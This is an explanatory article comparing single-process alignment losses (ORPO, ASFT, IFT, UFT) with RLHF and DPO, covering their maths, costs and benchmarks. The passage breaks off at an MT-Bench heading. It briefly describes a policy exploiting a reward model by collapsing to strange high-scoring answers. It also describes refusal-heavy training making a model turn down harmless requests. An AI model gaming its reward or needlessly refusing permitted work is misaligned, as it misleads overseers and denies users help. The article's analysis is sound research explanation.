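# Do single-process alignment methods match RLHF and DPO? Benchmarks, evidence and limits

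## The training recipes being compared

Alignment training turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant. It starts from a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model can continue almost any document, but it may well follow a question with more questions, as many web pages do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting web text is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In the literature on these training methods, "alignment" mostly means only that the model does what the user asked and avoids harmful answers.

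Developers usually align a model in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains the base model to reproduce example answers. Preference training then uses comparisons between answers, through either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). In 2024, two groups proposed replacing both stages with a single training run from the base model. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) introduced odds ratio preference optimization, and *Intuitive Fine-Tuning* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of that name (IFT). Both groups report that a single run can do about as well as the two stages, or better.

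### One prompt through RLHF

The classic recipe has three steps, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. One of their sample prompts, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", can illustrate the steps.

In the SFT step, a contractor writes a good answer to the career prompt. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer. Training changes the weights so as to lower the loss

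$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

At each position the model receives the prompt and the contractor's words so far, and training raises the probability of the contractor's next token. The loss contains no term for any other answer, so it doesn't distinguish a dull list of five ideas from an insulting one. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for SFT and went through them 16 times. Loss on held-out examples showed overfitting after the first pass, yet human raters still preferred the later versions.

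The second step builds a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. The model writes several answers to the career prompt, and a contractor ranks between four and nine of them. A ranking of $K$ answers breaks up into $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, so one prompt yields between 6 and 36. Each pair holds the prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The reward model $r_\phi$ is a copy of an SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. To get from scores to preferences, the recipe borrows a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

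$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_w)}+e^{r_\phi(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split among raters, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of them take the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training fits the scores to the contractors' choices by minimising

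$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The choices themselves are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and in a separate test reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time (69.6% for contractors whose choices they had never seen). A reward model of this kind is about as reliable as a second contractor, which is useful but a long way from an oracle.

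Reinforcement learning is the last step, and no human takes part in it. The model writes its own answer to the career prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

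Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the current model writes, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses $\beta\log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, from its score. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answers, and its scores become unreliable on answers very different from those. Without the penalty, the model can collapse to a few strange answers that score highly.

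The sequence worked well enough to become standard. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They rated SFT models above plain GPT-3 but below models trained with all three steps. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a software framework for such training, still presents these steps as the classic way to train a large language model.

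### What DPO removes and what it keeps

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same KL-penalised objective and noticed that one can skip most of the machinery. For any reward $r$, the objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

In words: take the reference model's probabilities and tilt them towards answers with a high reward. The normalising factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes the formula nearly useless for direct computation. But one can turn it round and solve for the reward:

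$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $h_\theta(y)$ stand for how far training has moved the log-probability of an answer from its value under the reference model:

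$$h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The DPO loss then compares this shift for the chosen and the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

When training begins, the model and the reference model are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen list of career ideas by 5 and lowers that of the rejected list by 5. The term inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, and the loss falls to 0.31. The gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the model still orders it, so the weight on this pair also falls, from 0.5 to 0.27 (leaving aside the constant $\beta$). Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could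 cause the model to degenerate.

DPO therefore removes the separate reward model. It also removes the need to sample answers from the model during training, since the loss needs only a fixed set of preference pairs. DPO keeps the reference model as the baseline for both shifts, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this baseline implicitly imposes the KL constraint.

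DPO also keeps the SFT start, because it assumes that the reference model could plausibly have written the answers in the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference when one exists. Otherwise, they first make one by ordinary SFT on the chosen answers.

### Two meanings of "single-stage"

Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "a single stage policy learning approach", and the phrase has caused some confusion. It is accurate if one starts counting after SFT, because DPO merges reward modelling with reinforcement learning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, count from the base model. On their count DPO is a two-stage method, and "one-stage" is the name for methods that add the SFT loss and a preference loss together:

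$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x,y_w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(x,y_w,y_l).$$

The chosen answer is both the text to imitate and the winner of the comparison, and $\lambda$ sets how much the comparison counts. ORPO and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) both have this form. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call the same idea "joint training" in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, and Hong and colleagues call it "monolithic". The term "single process" comes from Hua and colleagues, whose IFT method doesn't use rejected answers and so does not fit the formula above.

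A single-process method turns a base model into an aligned model in one training run, with no separate SFT stage. DPO as originally described does not qualify, because it starts from a model that has already been through SFT.

The definition concerns the training run, and the same loss can appear in either kind of recipe, so the starting model listed in a table of results is more informative than the name of the loss. Hua et al. and Gorbatovski et al. also train with ORPO on models that have already been through SFT, which makes the recipe sequential even though ORPO is a single-process loss. DPO's loss can also be applied directly to a base model. That takes only one run, but it is DPO without the SFT stage, and researchers include it as a baseline.

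### What each recipe costs

| Recipe | Training data | Models in memory at the heaviest stage | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | Example answers | 1 | 1 |
| RLHF with PPO | Example answers, preference pairs, further prompts without answers | 4 (trained model, reference model, reward model, value model) | 3 |
| SFT, then DPO | Example answers, preference pairs | 2 (trained model, reference model) | 2 |
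| ORPO | Preference pairs | 1 | 1 |
| IFT | Example answers | 1 | 1 |

PPO's value model estimates from an unfinished answer what reward the complete answer will earn. Using four models doesn't necessarily take four times the memory, because a frozen model needs less than one in training, and the reward model can be much smaller than the assistant. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter assistant. Still, Hua and colleagues left PPO out of their experiments because they lacked the computing power for it.

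The saving over DPO is smaller. Hong and colleagues count forward passes, each of which computes an answer's probability. DPO needs four for each preference pair, because two models must each process two answers, and ORPO needs two. But training also involves backward passes, which work out how to change the weights. Only the model being trained needs these, so both methods use the same number. ORPO therefore saves roughly a quarter of the computation per pair, by the common rule of thumb that a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Engineers using DPO can also run the frozen reference model over the whole dataset once and store the results, so that it doesn't take up memory during training.

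ORPO also saves the SFT run, though the value of that saving depends on scale. Gorbatovski and colleagues, working mostly with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, needed three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs for each training configuration, so a single extra run at that size takes little compute. Their whole study used about 651 GPU-days, which suggests that searching for good settings takes more compute than the extra run, and a second stage adds settings of its own.

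Preference labels cost money as well. ORPO needs them just as DPO does, and IFT is the exception.

The other reason to train in a single run is quality. Successive stages have different objectives, and an earlier stage can interfere with a later one. Hong and colleagues showed part of the problem in a pilot experiment. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs, and tracked the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers. Both rose, and at times the rejected answers were more probable than the chosen ones. SFT had taught the model the general style of the dialogues, including that of the bad answers, and a later preference stage would have to undo some of that. Hua and colleagues add that even slight overfitting during SFT may make the preference training that follows less effective.

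These are decent reasons to try a merged loss, but they don't show that merging solves the problem, because the two terms still affect the same weights, now simultaneously, and the results depend heavily on the choice of $\lambda$. The pilot also used only one very small model.

### Three claims that often run together

Comparisons support three different claims about a single-process method: that it beats SFT alone, that it beats DPO applied to a base model, and that it matches the full sequential recipe. Only the third would show that one training run can replace two.

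A single-process method should at least beat SFT alone. Preference training usually improves on SFT, as it did for InstructGPT, and a method like ORPO also learns from rejected answers, which SFT doesn't use.

A win over DPO on a base model is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because DPO assumes a competent reference model and a base model is a poor one. When Hua and colleagues ran DPO directly on Mistral-7B, an open base model, it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 8.58% on AlpacaEval 2, no better than the 8.67% of SFT alone. On this benchmark, a judge model compares a system's answers with those of GPT-4, and the win rate is adjusted statistically for differences in length.

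In the same experiments, IFT scored 13.27% in one run from the base model, and SFT followed by DPO scored 13.72%. IFT therefore clearly beat both of the weak baselines and came within half a point of the sequential recipe. On the same measure, Gorbatovski and colleagues found a much larger gap for Llama 3.1 8B. SFT alone scored 6.7%, ORPO in one run scored 14.8%, and SFT followed by DPO scored 23.4%. ORPO more than doubled the score of SFT but still fell almost nine points short of the sequential recipe it is meant to replace.

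Even a comparison with the full recipe depends on the data used to train each method. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained every method in that comparison on one dataset, UltraFeedback. Hua and colleagues report that their sequential model learned from 320,000 examples and their one-run IFT model from 120,000, so the half-point gap between them reflects a difference in data as well as method.

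## How single-process training losses work

A single training run from a base model has to teach both what an assistant's answer looks like and which answers people prefer. ORPO and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) add a penalty on rejected answers to the SFT loss. IFT alters the text that the model reads during training and uses no rejected answers. Unified fine-tuning (UFT) gives every example answer a perfect score and trains on these answers together with others that have their own scores.

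### ORPO's penalty on the rejected answer

In the pilot experiment by Hong and colleagues, SFT raised the probability of rejected answers as well as chosen ones. They attribute this to the SFT loss, which has no term specifically for the tokens of a bad answer. Unlikelihood training, an older technique, addresses the similar problem of endless repetition by adding a term $\log(1-p)$ for each unwanted token, but someone has to specify those tokens first. ORPO uses the rejected answer to each prompt as the unwanted text.

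The method works with an average probability per token. For an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens,

$$P(y) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}.$$

Without the averaging, a 100-token answer with a probability of 0.5 at each token would have a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, which is so small that the odds and the probability are practically the same number. But averaging also means that $P(y)$ is no longer a true probability, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out. For example, two different answers to one prompt can both have a $P$ of 0.9.

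Write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the chosen and the rejected answer. The ORPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_w \;+\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right).$$

The first term is ordinary SFT, averaged over tokens. The second has the Bradley–Terry form, with log-odds in place of a reward.

Suppose the chosen list of career ideas has $P_w = 0.5$ and the rejected list has $P_l = 0.4$. The SFT term is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. The odds are 1 and 0.667, so their ratio is 1.5, and $\sigma(\log 1.5) = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. The odds-ratio term is therefore $-\log 0.6 = 0.511$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, the loss totals $0.693 + 0.051 = 0.744$, and only 7% of it comes from the comparison between the two answers.

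The size of a term is a rough guide to its influence, since training follows the gradient. For the odds-ratio term, the direction of descent is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = \delta\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_w}{1-P_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_l}{1-P_l}\right), \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{odds}(y_l)}{\text{odds}(y_w)+\text{odds}(y_l)}.$$

The published formula lacks the minus sign on the left, which matters to anyone who implements it by hand. The factor $\delta$ works like the weighting in DPO: it is close to 1 when the model strongly favours the rejected answer and shrinks towards 0 as the model increasingly favours the chosen one. The denominators give an answer's gradient more weight as its probability rises. Hong and colleagues at one point describe the reverse, an amplification at low probability, but $1/(1-P)$ is close to 1 when $P$ is small.

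In the example, $\delta$ is 0.4, so the odds-ratio term pushes the chosen answer up with a strength of $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ and the rejected answer down with $0.4/0.6 = 0.667$. After multiplying by $\lambda = 0.1$ and adding the SFT term, the whole update is proportional to

$$1.08\,\nabla_\theta\log P_w \;-\; 0.067\,\nabla_\theta\log P_l.$$

The upward push on the chosen answer is 16 times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one.

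The same loss could be built from a ratio of probabilities instead of odds. To bring the preference term down to 0.127, the ratio inside the logarithm has to reach about 7.4. If $P_w$ stays at 0.5, $P_l$ must fall to 0.07 with a ratio of probabilities, but only to 0.12 with a ratio of odds. Hong and colleagues wanted the milder contrast because a base model has not yet learned to write answers, and suppressing the rejected text too hard may damage the language that both answers share. In their training runs, the average log-probability of rejected answers quickly dropped below −4 with probability ratios, but with odds ratios it got that low only after the model had begun to overfit.

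ORPO needs no reference model, and it saves about as much training time over DPO as that would suggest. On four A6000 GPUs, Hua and colleagues took about 40 hours to train on 60,000 pairs with DPO and about 30 hours with ORPO.

### What the weight λ changes

For the same pair of answers, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, different values of $\lambda$ give quite different training signals:

| $\lambda$ | ORPO loss | Share from the odds-ratio term | Push up on chosen answer | Push down on rejected answer |
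|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.744 | 7% | 1.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.949 | 27% | 1.40 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.204 | 42% | 1.80 | 0.67 |

Even the last row doesn't guarantee that the rejected answer becomes less likely. The two answers respond to the same prompt in similar language, so a step that raises one tends to raise the other. For a single plain gradient step on this pair alone, the rejected answer loses probability only if

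$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_w\cdot\nabla_\theta\log P_l}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\log P_l\rVert^2} \;<\; \frac{\text{push down}}{\text{push up}}.$$

The left side measures how much a push on the chosen answer also raises the rejected one, relative to a push on the rejected answer itself. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the threshold is about 6%, so almost any resemblance between the answers is enough for the rejected one to rise. At $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 37%.

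Real training uses batches of pairs and adaptive optimisers, so these thresholds are only rough guides. Still, they fit what Hong and colleagues saw when they trained Mistral-7B with three values of $\lambda$. At 0.1, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers stayed close together, and those of the rejected answers did not fall. At 0.5, chosen answers became more likely and rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected answers. On the much smaller OPT-350M, however, a $\lambda$ of 1.0 made rejected answers less likely while the log-probabilities of chosen answers rose about as much as under SFT, so the same setting can have different effects on different models and data.

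Results labelled "ORPO" can come from models trained with very different penalty weights. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B and got their best results with 1.0. In the Mistral-7B comparison, a higher weight helped with open-ended tasks such as roleplay but hurt mathematics and reasoning. The released Mistral models that made ORPO well known used 0.1, the lowest of these weights.

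### ASFT judges each answer separately

*ASFT* (2024) starts from a complaint about losses based on the Bradley–Terry formula, DPO's among them: they lower the probability of rejected answers faster than they raise that of chosen ones. The arithmetic is simple. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability is steeper than the slope for the chosen answer by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so the imbalance grows as the model learns the preference. ASFT replaces the comparison with one term for each answer:

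$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log P_w + \lambda\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\log\text{odds}(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\log\text{odds}(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

It looks elaborate, but applying $\sigma$ to log-odds simply returns the probability. Gorbatovski and colleagues use this to reduce the loss to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -(1+\lambda)\log P_w - \lambda\log(1-P_l).$$

The bracket multiplied by $\lambda$ is the loss of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier that should output 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. Like ORPO, ASFT doesn't need a reference model.

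For the pair above, ASFT gives $0.693 + 0.1\times(0.693 + 0.511) = 0.814$. Of the 0.120 that the $\lambda$ term adds, more than half is the SFT term over again. The rejected answer accounts for 0.051, or 6% of the total. (The number 0.511 turns up in both losses only because $P_w$ is exactly 0.5, which makes the odds of the chosen answer 1.)

ASFT's total is the higher one here, and it always will be. Written out in probabilities, the odds-ratio term of ORPO is

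$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log\frac{P_w(1-P_l)}{P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)},$$

and splitting the logarithm gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} + \lambda\log\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big].$$

The expression in square brackets has the same form as the probability that exactly one of two independent events happens, so it cannot exceed 1. Its logarithm is therefore at most zero, so ORPO's loss never exceeds ASFT's. In the example, the bracket is $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$, and $0.814 + 0.1\times\log 0.5$ again gives 0.744.

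Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that minimising the ASFT loss automatically minimises ORPO's. This holds at the end point, where $P_w$ reaches 1, $P_l$ reaches 0 and both losses vanish. No real training run gets there, and before that point the two losses have different slopes. Suppose the odds of both answers triple, raising $P_w$ from 0.5 to 0.75 and $P_l$ from 0.4 to 0.67. ORPO's odds-ratio term is pairwise, so it stays at 0.511 because the ratio is unchanged. The corresponding ASFT term is pointwise, and it rises from 1.204 to 1.386, mostly because the rejected answer is now more probable.

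Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that pointwise training on fixed datasets of preference pairs wastes some of the model's capacity. Some prompts have high scores for all of their answers, and others have low ones. They suggest that a pointwise loss keeps training the model to match those overall levels, even for pairs it already orders correctly, and that this uses capacity a pairwise loss would leave free for harder pairs.

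Their algebra also casts doubt on adding a separate SFT term to the loss, as both methods do. The preference part of each loss already contains $-\log P_w$, so the SFT term partly duplicates it. For this reason, they moved SFT back into a separate stage, which means training is no longer a single process.

### IFT mixes the model's guesses into the text

IFT addresses a different weakness of SFT. During SFT, the model always continues from a correct beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own output. Hua and colleagues say that SFT therefore overestimates the model, because it treats the model as certain to have reached each point of the example answer. If a model gives every token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.9, its chance of writing the whole answer is about 0.5%, yet SFT calculates the loss on the fiftieth token as though the first 49 were certain. Hua and colleagues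 compare this to a student who looks up each line of the solution before attempting the next.

Their remedy is to blend the model's own prediction into what it reads. Let $s_i^*$ be the prompt plus the example answer up to position $i$. IFT replaces it with

$$\hat{s}_i = (1-\lambda)\,s_i^* + \lambda\,\pi_\theta(s_{i-1}^*).$$

This $\lambda$ is unrelated to ORPO's, and Hua and colleagues set it to 0.2. The method adds embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, because text can't be added to a prediction directly. The model first reads the example answer and picks its most probable next token at every position. If the example says "take an evening course" and the model would have written "walk" instead of "course", the input at that position becomes 80% "course" and 20% "walk". The model must then predict the word that follows "course" in the example. When the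 model's guess matches the example, the input at that position stays the same.

The loss adds up the errors from every starting point $n$ to the end of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IFT}} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N}\sum_{i=n}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i^*\mid \hat{s}_i),$$

where $a_i^*$ is the next token of the example. Hua and colleagues intend the double sum to make training account for the effect of each token on later ones. Taken literally it does something else. The token at position $i$ appears in the sum once for each starting point up to $i$, so a three-token answer has weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the last token counts most. Their pseudo-code instead multiplies each token's loss by the sum of the losses from that token onwards. With equal losses and no decay factor, the weights are then 3, 2 and 1. The pseudo-code is closer to the stated intention, but it is a different loss from the equation.

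The printed program contains a third version of the loss. It computes predictions from the blended text, but then builds the final loss from the unblended predictions, which it computed with gradients switched off. The program could not train anything as printed, so the experiments must have used other code. These slips don't invalidate the results, but anyone reimplementing IFT from the paper has to guess which loss produced them.

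The central argument of Hua and colleagues also relies on an invalid inference. They reason that because a model's top choice at each position is at least as probable as the example's token, the model's own answer must be at least as probable as the example answer. Suppose the model gives "Take" a probability of 0.6 and "Learn" 0.4 as the first word, and its best continuation has probability 0.5 after "Take" and 0.9 after "Learn". Always choosing the top token produces an answer with probability 0.30, while the answer beginning with "Learn" has probability 0.36. They also show that the loss satisfies the Bellman equation, which in reinforcement learning relates the value of a state to the value of the next one. The equation holds by construction because they define the reward using the value of the next state, and this reward carries no information about what people like.

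The mismatch between training and use is real, and IFT reduces it a little, but only over one token, because the model makes each guess from the correct preceding text rather than from a stretch of its own writing. PPO reduces the mismatch much more because the model trains on complete answers of its own. Hua and colleagues report training times of about 20 hours for both SFT and IFT on 60,000 example answers. By the usual rule of thumb, IFT's extra forward pass should require about a third more compute than SFT, but IFT still needs less than the methods that process pairs.

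### What IFT can learn about bad answers

Unlike SFT, IFT exposes the model to some of the wrong tokens it predicts and trains it to return to the example after a slight deviation. However, the data do not indicate how bad a wrong token is.

At each position, the loss pushes down every token except the example's, in proportion to the probability the model gives it. If "walk" and an insult are equally probable, both go down by the same amount, even though "walk" would have led to a good answer. A preference pair provides the missing distinction between better and worse alternatives, because someone compared two plausible answers and marked one as worse.

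Hua and colleagues tested IFT against methods that use bad examples in Frozen Lake, a toy game where an agent crosses a grid to find a gift and loses if it falls through a hole in the ice. They gave SFT and IFT one optimal path, and gave DPO and ORPO the same path together with a worse one. They measured how far each trained network's weights were from those of a network trained on the best possible policy. IFT came closer than SFT and ORPO, and DPO came slightly closer than IFT.

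A method without negative examples can beat one that has them, at least in a small game. But the distance between weights is an imperfect measure, since two networks with quite different weights can behave identically. It also doesn't count how often the agent falls through the ice, which would have been the closest thing to a test of harmful behaviour.

### UFT puts demonstrations and scores into one loss

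*UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) turns example answers into feedback. Experts usually write or check these answers, so each gets a score $r$ of 1. Other answers have scores between 0 and 1 from people or models, or a label of good or bad. The model trains on all of these answers in the same run.

The loss relies on the quantity $h_\theta(y)$ from DPO, the shift in an answer's log-probability away from the reference model, which here is the base model itself. Multiplied by $\beta$, this shift serves as an implicit reward. With a squared error, the loss for an answer with score $r$ is

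$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UFT}} = \Big[\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y)\big) - r\Big]^2.$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in DPO but not in UFT, because UFT handles answers one at a time. Wang and colleagues leave it out, based on an alternative derivation from UNA, one of their earlier methods.

At the start of training the shift is 0, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 and an example answer has a loss of 0.25. In Wang and colleagues' first experiments, $\beta = 0.01$ worked best. With that setting, raising the log-probability of a 200-token answer by 100, or half a unit per token, brings $\sigma$ to 0.73 and the loss to 0.07. An answer with a score of 0 also starts with a loss of 0.25, and the loss initially pushes its log-probability down exactly as hard as it pushes an example answer's up. An answer with a score of 0.5 gets no push at the start. Bad answers therefore have far more influence than in ORPO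 with a small $\lambda$, if the dataset contains enough of them. In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues mixed 20,000 example answers with 20,000 scored ones.

The UFT paper offers a "heuristic proof" that this loss can stand in for SFT, arguing that it drives the implicit reward for an example answer to infinity and so maximises the answer's probability. The reward can't reach infinity, because no probability exceeds 1, but the loss falls steadily as the answer becomes more likely. UFT and SFT therefore both favour raising the probability of any one answer, but they balance answers differently across a dataset. UFT gives less weight to increasing an answer's log-probability as $\sigma$ approaches 1, while SFT weights every log-probability equally.

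Wang and colleagues attribute UFT's modest advantage over SFT on example answers to a KL term that keeps the model near the base model. But UFT's loss for example answers has no such term, and it keeps falling however far the model moves. A more likely explanation is that the loss pulls on the model less strongly as it moves away from the base model, though nobody seems to have tested this separately. UFT needs the reference model during training, so it saves a training run compared with SFT followed by DPO but doesn't reduce memory use.

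### What these losses imply for refusals

Hong and colleagues describe rejected answers as examples of a disfavoured style and argue that a minor penalty on them is enough. That seems reasonable for tone and layout, and all four methods should do well on instruction-following tests, where imitating good answers helps a lot. Harmful requests are harder because the rejected answer may have nothing wrong with its style. If someone asks how to rob a bank, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one may be a fluent, well-organised plan.

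Per-token averaging makes ORPO and ASFT rather insensitive to the opening of such an answer, which is the part that matters most. In a compliant answer of 200 tokens, every token after the first might have a probability of 0.6. If the probability of the first word (such as "Sure") falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the model becomes 50 times less likely to begin that way, but $P_l$ only falls from 0.60 to 0.59. This changes the value inside ORPO's $\sigma$ by about 0.05. DPO adds up log-probabilities without averaging, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the same drop changes the value inside its $\sigma$ by 0.39. ORPO and ASFT models probably learn to refuse mainly through the SFT term, from chosen answers that are refusals.

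Because ORPO's loss is pairwise, it also pushes the compliant answer down less as the refusal becomes more probable. Suppose that, for a harmful request, the refusal has $P_w = 0.8$ and the compliant answer has $P_l = 0.6$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, ORPO pushes the compliant answer down with a strength of 0.07. If the refusal rises to 0.95 and the compliant answer stays at 0.6, the push drops to 0.02. ASFT's push stays at 0.15 because its loss is pointwise, so the push depends only on the compliant answer's probability. A pointwise loss could therefore have an advantage on harmful requests even if it does worse on ordinary instructions.

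With IFT, the refusal rate should depend almost entirely on how many of the example answers are refusals and how closely the test prompts resemble the training prompts. The model can learn to begin with "I can't help with that", but no example marks an answer as wrong when it apologises and then complies anyway. No example marks a needless refusal as wrong either, so a dataset with many refusals could make the model turn down harmless requests, unless it also includes helpful answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

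UFT is in theory the best equipped of the four to discourage harmful answers, because training pushes down the probability of a low-scoring harmful answer at full strength. But if the people or models scoring the answers reward only helpfulness, a useful plan for a bank robbery may score well.

If the training data contain few harmful requests, all four losses could produce a capable assistant that has learned very little about when to refuse. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe UltraFeedback and UltraChat, the usual datasets in this field, as covering instructions, code, creative writing, reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. Their description does not mention harmful requests.

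## How instruction-following is scored

Researchers compare two training methods by grading the answers of the resulting models. An open request like "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" has no correct answer to check against. One solution is to ask a judge, either a person or a model, which of two answers is better or how good a single answer is. The other is to add a condition that a program can check, such as "use exactly five bullet points", and grade only whether the answer meets it.

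| Instrument | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | GPT-4 | Win rate |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | None | GPT-4 | Mean grade from 1 to 10 |
| Arena-Hard (2024) | 500 | An early GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| WildBench (second version) | 1,024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat | GPT-4 Turbo | Mean reward, or a grade without opponents |
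| IFEval | 541 | None | Program | Share of conditions met |
| IFBench | 300 | None | Program | Share of conditions met |
| Reward-model win rate | Any held-out set | The rival method | Reward model | Win rate |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever users type | Another anonymous model | Users | Rating |

### Human votes

Benchmarks that use a judge model are meant to predict human preferences cheaply, and their designers usually check them against Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) reports about 30,000 votes from the site's first month, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) reports a total of over a million a year later. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) treats the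 site as only a "silver standard", since internet users may reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

People also often disagree with one another. Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers to the MT-Bench questions. Excluding ties, two raters picked the same winner 81% of the time. With ties included, they agreed on 63% of first-turn comparisons, compared with 33% for random guessing. A judge model that matches people about 80% of the time, excluding ties, therefore agrees with them about as often as they agree with one another.

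Human comparison is slow and expensive, so researchers who train dozens of variants of a small model rarely pay for it. The papers that introduced ORPO, ASFT, IFT and UFT do not appear to report human ratings. If that is correct, no single-process method has yet been tested with the kind of human comparison that established RLHF.

### MT-Bench

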